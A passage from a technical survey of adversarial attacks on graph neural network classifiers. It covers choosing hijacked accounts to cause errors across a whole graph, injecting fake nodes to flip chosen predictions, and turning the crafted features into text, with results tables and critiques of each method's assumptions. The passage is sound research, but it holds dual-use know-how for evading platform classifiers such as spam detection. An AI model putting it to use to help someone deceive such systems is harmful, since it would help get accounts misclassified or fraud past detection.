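| Average per victim | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Total with a greedy search instead | 385 | 484 | 357 | 2,038 |

On the citation graphs, one or two well-chosen edges are usually enough to change the chosen prediction. The greedy search and the full method differ by only 9 flips on PubMed and 55 on Cora, which suggests that making one change at a time, as Nettack does, loses little when so few changes are needed.

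These figures count edges, but an outsider has to control the account at the other end of each link. Because the best endpoints change with the victim, 330 flips could require up to 330 accounts. Attacking 250 victims with Zang and colleagues' anchors would take nearly 2,000 flips and fail on about one victim in six, but it would require only eight accounts.

The smallest sufficient budget also measures how fragile each prediction is. Zhang and colleagues found that it rises with the victim's degree, as the averaging example would suggest, but that for many nodes it is less than half the number of neighbours. They also sorted the nodes into ten groups by this budget and compared the GCN's confidence with its accuracy in each. The model was overconfident on the nodes that were easiest to attack and underconfident on the hardest. A platform that accepts only high-confidence predictions would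 therefore still accept some that flipping a single edge can change.

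## Choosing a few existing nodes that damage the whole graph

Suppose an attacker can hijack about thirty accounts on a platform and wants its classifier to make as many mistakes as possible, no matter on which accounts. In this whole-graph attack, one set of changes has to cause all the errors. The anchors that Zang and colleagues found don't solve this problem, because each attack with them rewires the links of a single victim. With so few accounts, the attacker's main decision is which ones to hijack.

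### At most r nodes, and no celebrities

Ma and colleagues wrote this decision as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{S\subseteq V}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal L_j\big(H(S)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|\le r,\quad d_i\le m\ \text{ for every } i\in S$$

V is the set of all N nodes, S is the set of attacker nodes and r is the node budget. The degree d_i counts node i's neighbours plus the node itself, and the cap m on degree stops the attacker from choosing highly connected nodes such as celebrity accounts. H(S) contains the model's scores after the attacker adds a vector ε to the features of every node in S. The loss of node j is the highest score of any class minus the score of the correct class, so it is zero for every node the model classifies correctly.

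Every attacker node receives the same perturbation ε. A real attacker would probably write a different post for each account, but fixing ε let Ma and colleagues study the choice of nodes on its own. In this evasion attack, the attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions, so they cannot compute the objective and have to choose the attacker nodes S based on the graph.

### How a random walk replaces the gradient

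Suppose first that the attacker changes only node i. To first order, the total loss changes by

$$\tilde\Delta_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_j}{\partial H_j}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon$$

The factor ∂H_j/∂X_i measures how strongly node i's features move node j's scores, and ∂L_j/∂H_j measures how strongly those scores move the loss. The attacker knows neither, but Ma and colleagues make three assumptions that remove the need to know them:

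- The model is a GCN that gives each of a node's d neighbours (itself included) the same weight 1/d, instead of the degree-scaled weights of the standard GCN.
- The nonlinearity blocks some of the paths from input features to output scores. Each path stays open with the same probability ρ, independently of the others.
- All nodes draw their labels from one distribution, and the model confuses any given pair of classes equally often everywhere in the graph.

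The first two assumptions give the expected value of ∂H_j/∂X_i as ρ times the product of the weight matrices times the number [P^L]_ji. Here P is the matrix of a random walk, with P_ij = 1/d_i if j is a neighbour of i or i itself, and 0 otherwise. The entry [P^L]_ji is the probability that a walker who starts at j, and at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put, stands at i after L steps. The third assumption makes the expected value of ∂L_j/∂H_j the same vector c for every node. Everything except the random walk then collects into one constant C, which does not depend on i:

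$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde\Delta_i\big]=C\sum_{j=1}^{N}\,[P^L]_{ji}$$

This sum is called the random-walk column sum (RWCS). An attacker can compute it from the graph alone and choose the r permitted nodes with the highest scores.

A star with a centre and four leaves shows how the RWCS score behaves. The centre has d = 5 and each leaf has d = 2. After one step, a walker from any leaf is at the centre with probability 1/2, and a walker who started at the centre is still there with probability 1/5, so the centre scores 4 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 2.2. A leaf gets 1/2 from its own walker and 1/5 from the centre's, for a total of 0.7. The scores of all five nodes add up to 5 because each of the five walkers ends up somewhere. After two steps, the centre scores 1.84 and each leaf 0.79. With longer walks, these scores approach 1.92 and 0.77, which are proportional to the degrees.

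The derivation of RWCS has two weaknesses. The loss is constant at zero for nodes that the model classifies correctly, so only misclassified nodes contribute to the gradient. Strictly speaking, RWCS therefore ranks nodes by how much perturbing them worsens existing mistakes. The derivation also needs the constant C to be nonzero. The entry of c for each class is the share of nodes that the model assigns to that class minus the share that belongs to it. If the model predicted every class exactly as often as it occurs, C would be zero and the formula would give no reason to prefer any node.

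### Loss keeps rising after the errors stop

Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on CiteSeer with increasingly strong feature changes. When they chose the nodes by RWCS, the loss rose almost linearly, as the first-order formula predicts, while accuracy fell at first but soon levelled off. Choosing nodes by PageRank, a closely related score, had the same effect.

A misclassified node's loss can keep growing without limit, but the node still counts as only one error. High-scoring attacker nodes often influence the same victims, so a second one mostly affects nodes that the first has already caused to be misclassified.

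A function of a set is submodular if adding an element to a large set never increases the function more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one. Suppose that whenever a set of attacker nodes flips a victim, one of them could have done so alone. Each attacker node then has a list of victims, the number of errors is the size of the combined list, and overlaps between the lists produce diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues prove that the error rate is approximately submodular under a looser but still demanding condition. More than r/(r + 1) of the nodes that any set of attacker nodes flips must be nodes that at least one member could flip alone, where r is the number of attacker nodes. With 27 attacker nodes, that share is over 96%, so the condition can hold only if the feature change is so strong that attacker nodes rarely have to act together to flip a victim.

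### The greedy correction, line by line

Greedy selection works well on functions that are nearly submodular, so Ma and colleagues replaced the one-off ranking with a step-by-step procedure, GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS):

1. Compute P^L with L = 4. In each row j, replace the 30 largest non-zero entries with 1 and all others with 0. Row j now lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on node j.
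2. Make a list of candidates: all nodes whose degree is at most m.
3. For each candidate, count the rows in which it has a 1. Add the candidate with the highest count to the attack set.
4. Remove that node and its direct neighbours from the candidates, since neighbours tend to influence the same victims.
5. Set every row in which the chosen node had a 1 to zero, which treats those victims as already misclassified.
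6. Return to step 3 until the attack set has r nodes.

The count in step 3 measures how many victims a node can reach, whereas RWCS adds up how strongly it reaches them.

For example, two hubs, A and B, might share eight followers, with two more accounts following only A and one more following only B. Elsewhere in the graph, an account C has five followers of its own. After one step of the random walk, the scores are 3.76 for A, 3.27 for B and 2.67 for C, so an RWCS attacker with a budget of two picks A and B, which together have 11 followers. The greedy procedure also picks A first, but then deletes the rows of A's ten followers. This reduces B's follower count from 9 to 1 and leaves C's at 5, so the procedure picks C next. A and C together have 15 followers.

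Whether that is the better choice depends on the strength of the feature change. A follower shared by A and B averages over itself and both hubs, so each hub supplies a third of its vector. Every other follower gets half of its vector from its one hub. If the change is strong enough that the attacker needs to control only 30% of a follower's vector to flip it, A and C flip 15 followers, while A and B flip 11. If a weaker change requires 40%, A and C flip only 7, because A alone can no longer flip the eight shared followers. A and B still flip 11. The greedy correction is therefore right when the change is strong, but it can backfire when the change is weak.

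### What 1% of the nodes can do

The experiments used 40 random splits of each citation graph, with 60% of the nodes for training and 20% for testing. The attacker controlled 1% of the nodes and changed 2% of the features of each. On Cora, that is 27 nodes and 28 words per node. The degree cap was the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% of nodes. The models were a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer JK-Net, which uses the output of every layer, not only the last, for its final prediction. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

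| | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, JK-Net | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random nodes | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

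For the GCN on Cora, perturbing 27 random nodes lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and perturbing 27 greedily chosen nodes lowered it by 7.1. Over the whole graph, 7.1 points would mean about 190 extra errors, or seven per attacker node. Choosing the permitted nodes with the highest degree worked as well as the greedy procedure (78.2% accuracy against 78.5%), and did so again under two stricter caps. For JK-Net on PubMed, the two methods differ by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. The greedy choice is clearly better on CiteSeer and for JK-Net on Cora, by 2 to 8 points.

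RWCS did no better than random choice on two of the three JK-Nets. When the cap excluded the best-connected 30% of nodes, it did far worse than random choice on Cora, leaving the JK-Net with 79.3% accuracy against 70.7% for random nodes. This is probably because a node with few links can score highly only if its neighbours also have few links. Such nodes tend to sit in small clusters at the edge of the graph, where they strongly influence a few nodes and don't affect the rest.

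The seven-layer JK-Net was much more fragile than the two-layer GCN. Its receptive field covers seven hops, so 27 nodes can reach a large part of Cora. Shallow networks can be fragile too. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* reran the same set-up on a two-layer graph attention network, and GC-RWCS reduced its accuracy on Cora from 87.7% to 57.1%.

### How much the "black-box" attacker knows

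The attacker can choose the nodes using only the graph, but Ma and colleagues computed the vector ε using gradients from the model under attack, to which the attacker supposedly has no access. They averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature over all nodes, took the 2% of features with the largest averages, and moved each of these by 1 in the direction that raises the loss.

They argue that the gradients supply only a short list of important features and a direction for each, which an attacker could plausibly know from experience, as spammers know which words look like spam. To test this without gradients, they generated two artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each and told the attacker a couple of the most important features. GC-RWCS lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on one graph and from 85.2% to 77.5% on the other, where choosing nodes by degree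 did equally well (77.4%). The test was easy because the labels came from a weighted sum over each node's neighbourhood, which is almost exactly what a GCN computes.

The changes are also unrealistic on word data. In Cora, each feature marks a word as absent (0) or present (1), so moving it by 1 in a fixed direction can produce −1 or 2. Jo and colleagues call attacks that put continuous values into binary features "blatant and easily distinguishable". The results from their own detector, an autoencoder trained on the attacked data, only partly support this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.77 on RWCS changes to Cora at an attack rate of 4%, and 0.94 at 16%. An older test based on which words occur together scored only 0.52 to 0.63.

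### The attack as influence maximisation

GC-RWCS rests on rules of thumb, such as keeping the 30 largest entries per row. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* gets to a similar procedure by maximising the number of errors directly. It keeps the assumption about independently open paths, under which the expected scores change in a straight line as the attacker's influence grows. A wrong class k overtakes the correct class y of node j when

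$$\sum_{i\in S}[P^L]_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{H_{jy}-H_{jk}}{(W_k-W_y)^{T}\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the margin over class k before the attack, and the denominator is how much one unit of influence reduces that margin. W_k contains the model's merged weights for class k. If ε raises the scores of several wrong classes relative to the correct one, the node's threshold is the lowest of the thresholds for those classes. For example, if one unit of influence reduces the margin by 2, a node with a margin of 0.6 has a threshold of 0.3 and a node with a margin of 0.8 has a threshold of 0.4. These are the two cases in the hub example.

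Social network researchers had already studied a similar problem, called influence maximisation. A company gives a product to a few people so that as many others as possible adopt it, and each person adopts it once the combined influence of friends who use it passes a personal threshold. The attack is simpler in one way, because only the attacker nodes spread influence, and a misclassified node does not mislead others.

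Even so, finding the best set of attacker nodes is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient exact method. The proof turns any set-cover problem, which asks whether r of some given sets together contain every element, into an attack. Each set becomes a possible attacker node, each element becomes a victim, and the thresholds are low enough for one attacker node to flip any victim it reaches. Finding the best r attacker nodes would then answer the set-cover question.

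The attacker doesn't know the thresholds either, since they depend on the model's weights. The way out is to treat them as random. If the probability density of each threshold never rises over the positive numbers, the expected number of errors is submodular, even when the thresholds of neighbouring nodes depend on each other. By a classic result, greedy selection then achieves at least 63% of the largest possible expected gain. The paper derives two attacks from this:

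- InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are spread evenly between some negative number and a. Its objective is to maximise the sum, over all victims, of the attacker's influence on each, counted only up to a.
- InfMax-Norm assumes a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, which replaces the sharp cut-off at a with a gradual one.

Without the cap a, InfMax-Unif is the same as the older RWCS. If the attacker first reduces the matrix to ones and zeros and then caps each victim's total at 1, the method is the same as the older GC-RWCS without the removal of neighbours. In the hub example, without a cap, A and B have a total influence of 6.8 on the followers, while A and C have 6.2. With a cap of 0.3, the totals are 3.3 and 4.5, so A and C become the better pair.

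The guarantee covers the expected number of errors under an assumed distribution of thresholds, not the number in any particular model. A bell curve centered on zero puts half of all thresholds below zero, which would mean the model misclassifies half the nodes before the attack. The real GCN on Cora misclassifies about 15%. This mismatch doesn't affect which nodes are chosen, because the choice depends only on the curve's shape above zero. To check that shape, the paper reports thresholds from 1,000 separately trained GCNs on Cora. For most of the nodes examined, the density fell over the positive range, as the bell curve assumes.

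The revised experiments dealt with the leaked gradients by training 20 GCNs on other splits of the data. The attacker keeps only features whose gradients have the same sign in at least 80% of these models, and the 2% with the largest average gradients form ε. The attack therefore uses no information from the model under attack, but it still needs labels to train the 20 GCNs, which makes it a grey-box attack under the definitions of Jin and colleagues.

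The feature changes grew from 1 to 10 at the same time. For a GCN on Cora, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy to 70.0% and InfMax-Unif to 68.8%, compared with 78.3% and 77.9% in the original set-up. The more restricted attacker did more damage, probably because the feature changes were ten times larger. InfMax's better theory brought only a small gain. Under the 10% cap, the better InfMax variant beat GC-RWCS by at most 2.9 points in nine combinations of graph and model, and under the 30% cap by up to 5.2. With very small feature changes, plain RWCS sometimes beat InfMax-Unif, as the hub example suggests.

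### Choosing nodes and words together

All these methods fix ε first and then look for nodes. *GAIM* describes an attack that chooses both together, using a linear surrogate model like Nettack's. Because each feature contributes separately in such a model, the attacker can find the best change for one victim without a search. The attacker moves each feature to its upper or lower limit, whichever helps, and keeps the most useful changes up to the feature budget. On binary data, the limits are 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid list of words.

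For each candidate node, GAIM finds which nodes it could flip on its own, and to which class. The candidate's score is the largest number of nodes it could flip to the same class. GAIM counts only one class because an account has only one set of features, and words that push one neighbour towards "spam" would partly cancel out words that push another towards "automated" in a single post. The final post uses the words that occur most often among the best changes for the individual victims. GAIM then picks the highest-scoring candidates, counting each victim only once.

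Three publications have tested this kind of attack on a two-layer GCN on Cora, with 1% of nodes, 2% of features and a 10% degree cap. Test accuracies in per cent were:

| | Ma and colleagues | InfMax experiments | *GAIM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Random nodes | 81.3 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 70.0 | 83.1 |
| InfMax-Unif | not tested | 68.8 | 83.5 |
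| GAIM | not tested | not tested | 67.6 |

The columns do not form a single ranking, because *GAIM* uses only the largest component of Cora and the strength of its shared feature change may also differ. GC-RWCS is clearly better than random choice in the first two columns and slightly worse in the third. Spreading out the attacker nodes helps only if each one is strong enough on its own.

GAIM's result of 67.6% is still striking, because it only switches about 28 words per node between present and absent, while the InfMax attacks moved each feature by 10. Much of the advantage comes from choosing the words separately for each attacker node. When all attacker nodes shared one change, GAIM left the GCN at 77.7% accuracy, about two points lower than choosing nodes by degree, a difference within the noise. Without the rule that all victims should move to the same class, the attack was about 4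 points weaker on average across the citation graphs and models.

GAIM is not always the strongest attack. Against a graph attention network on Cora, it lowered accuracy only to 61.2%, while InfMax-Unif lowered it to 52.7%. The paper's text and table also do not match in places. The text gives an average drop of 13.0 points on PubMed, but the accuracies in the table imply 31.6.

The node budget had more effect than the feature budget. With 5% of nodes perturbed, the GCN's accuracy averaged 24.5% over the three citation graphs, not far above random guessing. Changing more features per node strengthened the attack only up to a point. On Reddit, perturbing 0.1% of the nodes, or about 233, lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, while perturbing the same number of random nodes lowered it only to 93.8%. But Reddit's features are embeddings without natural limits, and GAIM allowed any value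 between the smallest and largest in the whole dataset, so a post with the altered features may not exist.

*GAIM* also covers two attacks aimed at a particular class. The first lowers accuracy only for nodes of that class, for instance to get genuine users blocked. The second, a chosen-label attack on the whole graph, tries to get as many nodes as possible classified into that class. It worked somewhat less well, which is unsurprising, since it needs nodes to receive one specific label, while any wrong label is enough for the first attack.

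### Newer ways to pick nodes

The most recent theory concerns how strongly to change each node when the attacker can reach all of them. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, again drop the nonlinearity and look for the feature change that shifts the scores most, given a limit γ on its total squared size. The best change has a closed form:

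$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\;w_1^{T}$$

The column vector in the middle holds the square root of every node's degree, rescaled to length 1. The vector w₁ is the combination of features that the model's weights amplify most. Every node's change therefore has the same direction, which depends only on the weights. The size of the change depends only on the graph and grows with the square root of the node's degree.

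In the star, the centre receives 5/13 of the squared budget and each leaf 2/13. RWCS gives them the same shares of the total score after a very long walk. Two different derivations thus lead to the same allocation by degree, which may be why choosing nodes by degree is so hard to beat on simple GCNs.

With a limit of 10 on the total size of the change, this attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0% on Cora and from 78.1% to 40.6% on PubMed. Spread over Cora's 2,708 nodes, that is only about 0.19 per node. But the attacker has to know the weights and be able to edit every account, so these figures aren't comparable with the results for 27 nodes. For an attacker with limited access, Mafi and colleagues keep the same allocation but restrict it to the accounts within reach. They call this version a heuristic, but it did more damage than spreading the budget evenly or choosing nodes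 at random. It divides a budget among accounts the attacker already has, and doesn't choose which 27 to acquire.

Other recent attacks choose nodes by their position in the graph. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks With Node Voting Mechanism*, let nodes vote on which others matter most, using only the graph's structure. For graphs that change over time, *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) proposes splitting the budget between nodes that are gaining links quickly and nodes that bridge communities. The evidence from static graphs for favouring bridges is mixed. Ma and colleagues also tried picking the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths. For JK-Net on Cora, this left accuracy at 60.5%, almost the same as picking by degree (60.7%), while the greedy procedure lowered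 it to 52.7%.

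## Injecting a new node to change one chosen prediction

Opening a new account is much easier than taking over an existing one. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spammer who cannot add or remove friendships between other users but can open an account, write its profile and link it to existing users.

Linking the new node to the victim is harder than creating it. Where friendships need confirmation, the victim has to accept a stranger's request. A fake paper can cite any real one, and a fake account can usually follow anyone, but whether such a link affects the victim depends on how the model uses its direction. The benchmark models treat links as two-way, so a new citation can change the predicted topic of the cited paper. If a platform's model used only the accounts that a user follows, a new follower would not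 affect the prediction for that user. The experiments below assume that the attacker can make every link it attempts.

The attacker then has to choose the new node's features and edges, and sometimes, in a poisoning attack, its label. NIPA, an early poisoning method, picks labels and edges by reinforcement learning and sets the features to averages plus random noise. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* objects that an attacker often doesn't know the standards a platform uses to label accounts. Evasion attacks need no label, because the new node arrives after training.

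With one victim and one edge, the easy choice is to link the new account to the victim. An account with a single link has d̃ = 2, like the quiet friend in the earlier GCN example. If the victim has three friends, the new link raises its d̃ from 4 to 5. The new account's features then have a weight of 1/√10, or 0.32, in the victim's sum, while the victim's own features have a weight of 0.20. If the new account had four links, its weight would fall to 0.20.

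### Optimising one fake node for one victim

The new node's most damaging features and edges depend on each other, so OPTI, a method from the same 2021 paper, optimises them together. The attacker adds a node with arbitrary features and edges, runs a surrogate model on the enlarged graph and computes the victim's margin. Gradient descent then adjusts the features and edges to lower the margin until it stops falling.

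An edge either exists or doesn't, so there is no small change for a gradient to follow. OPTI handles this with a technique called Gumbel-Top-k. Each possible endpoint i gets a score z_i, which the attacker converts into a fraction:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big((z_i+\epsilon G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((z_j+\epsilon G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

G_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, ε controls how much of it to add, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the fractions favour the highest score. For example, if three endpoints have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, a temperature of 1 without noise gives the fractions 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, which is close to choosing one edge but still has a gradient. The noise sometimes puts the second endpoint ahead, so the search tries it too.

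To choose k edges, the attacker repeats the calculation k times, excluding the edges already chosen, and then rounds the fractions to whole edges. The attacker chooses words the same way when each feature marks a word as present or absent.

### Replacing the optimisation with a trained generator

OPTI optimizes a new node from scratch for each victim. G-NIA, the second method in the paper, trains two small neural networks once and reuses them. The first produces the new node's features from the surrogate's vector for the victim and the surrogate's weights for the correct class and the most likely wrong class. The second uses those features to score the victim and its direct neighbours as nodes the new node could connect to. Training lowers the victims' margins, as in OPTI, but adjusts the networks instead of one node.

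In the main experiments, each attack added one node with one edge to change one prediction. The table gives the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified.

| | Reddit | ogbn-products | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, test nodes | 8.15 | 21.01 | 22.04 |
| OPTI, every node as a victim in turn | 100 | 98.60 | 94.98 |
| OPTI, tighter word limit on CiteSeer | 100 | 98.60 | 86.97 |
| G-NIA, test nodes | 99.90 | 98.76 | 85.55 |

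These rates include nodes that the model had already misclassified before the attack, about a fifth of the test nodes on CiteSeer. G-NIA nearly matched OPTI even though it never saw its test nodes during training.

On Reddit, G-NIA took 0.00253 seconds per attack and OPTI took 1.17 seconds, about 460 times as long (the paper rounds this to 500). Attacking all the test nodes took 5 seconds with G-NIA and 39 minutes with OPTI. These times exclude training the generator. One second is short enough for an attacker with a single victim, so the speed matters mainly for attacks on thousands of accounts and for researchers who run robustness tests.

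Both parts of the generator contributed to the result. On Reddit, choosing the endpoint at random from the victim and its neighbours cut G-NIA's effect by about half. When the edge network could not use the generated features, the misclassification rate fell from 99.9% to 62%. Using random features weakened the attack the most.

G-NIA also attacked three victims at once with one new node when the victims were at most two hops apart. It left 92.6% of these victims misclassified on Reddit, 95.4% on ogbn-products and 63.5% on CiteSeer.

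### How loose limits on features help the attacker

On Reddit and ogbn-products, the attack only limits the injected node's features to the range of values in the existing data, as *GAIM* did on Reddit. An ordinary post may have extreme values in a few of Reddit's 602 features, but the injected post can have them in all 602. If the extremes are ten times the typical size, the injected vector can be ten times as long as an ordinary one and affect the victim as much as ten ordinary neighbours.

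The paper's evidence that the new nodes look normal is four two-dimensional t-SNE plots, where they appear among real nodes. This method tries to keep similar points close together but doesn't preserve distances, so an outlier can easily appear among normal nodes.

The graphs were also unusually easy to attack. To save computation, the experiments used samples of about 10,000 nodes from Reddit and ogbn-products. The average Reddit post has about 100 or more links in the full graph but only 3.7 in the sample. A GCN gives a new node with one link a weight of about 0.30 if the victim has 3.7 links, but 0.07 if it has 100. The 100% success rate on the Reddit sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the full graph.

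On CiteSeer, OPTI's rate was 94.98% when the fake paper could have as many vocabulary words as the real paper with the most, and 86.97% when it could have only the average number. This gives a rough idea of how much looser limits help the attack.

Differences in setup complicate the comparison between injecting a node and attacking an existing one. Finkelshtein and colleagues changed up to 37 words in the victim's least-connected neighbour on CiteSeer, and the GCN then misclassified 65.5% of the nodes, compared with 85.55% for G-NIA. But their attacker had to modify a real paper, and most of its words might still support the victim's correct label. An attacker who adds a fake paper can choose every word, as well as the link, to cause the misclassification. The models' training data also differed. A fairer test would let the attacker replace the neighbour's entire text with the same number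 of words.

The looser limits also seem to help attacks carry over to other models. Attacks that G-NIA generated against a GCN were also tested on a graph attention network and on APPNP, a model that spreads predictions over more than two hops. They still caused misclassification rates above 94% on Reddit and ogbn-products. On CiteSeer, the rates were only 36.5% for the graph attention network and 28.9% for APPNP, compared with 21.1% and 19.9% without any attack.

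### Attacks that see only the model's outputs

An attacker who cannot build a good surrogate may still be able to query the real model. Ju and colleagues turned this into a sequence of decisions and trained an attacker, GA2C, by reinforcement learning. (*Let Graph be the Go Board* presents a later version, G²A2C.) The attack on one victim works as follows:

1. A "node generator" looks at the victim's neighbourhood and produces a list of words for a new node.
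2. An "edge sampler" links the new node to one existing node, with a built-in preference for the victim's direct neighbours.
3. The attacker queries the model. The reward is the increase in the loss on the victim's original prediction, with a bonus if the prediction changes.
4. The attacker adds more edges, then more nodes, until the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 words from 1,000, so the attacker can't estimate the value of each list separately. GA2C instead learns a probability for each word and each edge, and uses an "actor-critic" method to improve these probabilities. The actor makes the choices, and the critic predicts the total reward still to come. If R is the total reward that actually followed action a and V is the critic's prediction, training minimises

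$$-\log p(a)\,(R-V)$$

An action that did better than predicted becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely.

The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy after a separate attack on each test node. Each new node had as many words and links as the average node in the dataset, and G-NIA had to use a surrogate model.

| | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
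| G-NIA, one new node | 65.7 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| GA2C, one new node | 62.6 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| GA2C, two new nodes | 57.6 | 66.2 | 53.3 |
| GA2C, three new nodes | 51.8 | 57.1 | 52.8 |

G-NIA's misclassification rate on CiteSeer fell from 85.55% in its original evaluation to 34.3%, only 4.6 points above the error rate without an attack. Ju and colleagues attribute the fall to switching from full access to the target model to a surrogate model. This explanation fits G-NIA's weak results on other architectures.

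Injecting a node lowered accuracy much more when GA2C chose both its features and its edges. With one new node on Cora, accuracy fell by 3.3 points when GA2C chose only the features (words) and the edges were random, by 2.7 points when it chose only the edges and the features were random, and by 10.7 points when it chose both.

The number of injected nodes mattered most, as in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, but here the edges per node came second and the words per node last. Adding words stopped helping at about 1.5 times the average. The ranking is useful to a platform deciding whether to limit new accounts or new links, but tripling the nodes also triples the total number of edges and words, so it doesn't show that a node does more damage than the edges it comes with. On CiteSeer, doubling the edges per node pushed accuracy below 50%, a larger drop than three nodes with the usual number of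 edges caused.

GA2C needs the model's class probabilities, but not its gradients or the true labels. In one variant, the reward depended only on accuracy, so a change that didn't flip the prediction produced no reward. With three new nodes, this variant left accuracy on Cora at 71.3%, compared with 57.1% for the standard version. A platform that shows users only the final label would probably weaken the attack in a similar way.

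### Forcing a particular label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, used reinforcement learning for G²-SNIA, an attack that tries to make the model give the victim node a label the attacker chose. The new node has one edge, to the victim, so the attacker chooses only the new node's words. The agent adds them one at a time, and the reward for each is the increase in the log-probability of the chosen label. The new node can have no more vocabulary words than the real paper with the most.

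They attacked 1,000 victims with every possible label in turn. Averaged over the labels, the success rates in per cent were:

| | Cora, GCN | Cora, GCNII | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Most common words of the chosen class | 41 | 33 | 37 | 34 |
| AFGSM, using a surrogate | 75 | 47 | 78 | 47 |
| G²-SNIA | 76 | 55 | 81 | 62 |

The first row is above zero because some victims already have the chosen label. AFGSM is an older injection method that picks words using a gradient approximation. Against a GCN, querying the model gave the attacker almost no advantage over AFGSM, which used a similar surrogate model trained on the same data. The advantage was larger against GCNII, a deep network that mixes each node's original features back in at every layer.

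Average success rates also don't show the large differences between labels. On Cora, the success rate against GCNII ranged from 16.8% for the hardest label to 83.5% for the easiest.

Finkelshtein and colleagues got a chosen label in only 17.0% of cases on Cora by changing 14 words in the victim's least-connected neighbour. The success rates are not directly comparable, but a blank node linked directly to the victim is clearly much better for forcing a chosen label. Even the common-words baseline, which uses no optimisation, more than doubled the success rate on every pairing in the table.

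### TIRBA and the meaning of a word budget

TIRBA, the method in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, builds on the same actor-critic approach. It steers the new node's features towards the average features of the victim's second most likely class, which is usually the easiest to reach. Its feature and edge networks exchange information, and its critic uses how far the victim's vector has moved from those of its neighbours.

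The main test allowed one injected node and one edge per victim. TIRBA always uses the first edge to attach the node to the victim, so the edge network had no edges left to select. The table gives a GCN's misclassification rates in per cent.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random new node | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| G²A2C | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
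| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

TIRBA nearly doubled G²A2C's rate on Cora, but its training penalty sets a looser limit on features than its stated budget does. The budget counts how many features are above zero, while the penalty adds up their values, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The method's formulas contain no step that rounds these values. For example, a node that has all 1,433 of Cora's words at a value of 0.013 has a total of about 19, the average number of words in a real paper. With a budget of 19, this node would incur no penalty, even though no paper could contain 1.3% of every word.

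The PubMed column is suspicious for a related reason. A single random node raised the misclassification rate from 23.7% to 62.8%, whereas in Ju and colleagues' test, accuracy on PubMed was 79.0% with one random node per victim. PubMed's real word frequencies are small fractions, so the random nodes most likely had far larger values. If so, much of the damage came from the scale of the features and not from the choice of words.

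### From feature vectors to written text

An attacker on a real platform uploads text, which the platform converts into features by a method the attacker may not know. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to write that text. Its attacks targeted all test nodes together, so the results measure how much effectiveness an attack loses by using text, not how vulnerable a single victim is.

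With 60 fake papers on Cora, directly optimised feature vectors cut a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. The three text methods did less damage:

- Optimise a vector, then use a model that turns vectors back into text. The recovered text had an average similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Extra pressure to resemble real papers raised this to 0.67. The best attack left accuracy at 65.8%, and the text was incoherent.
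- Ask a language model for a paper that is unlike its neighbours, off topic, or a mixture of every topic. The text was readable, but accuracy stayed at 80.8% or higher.
- Optimise a list of words, then ask a language model to write a paper that contains them and avoids the rest of the vocabulary. This left accuracy at about 48% if the defender's features were also word lists.

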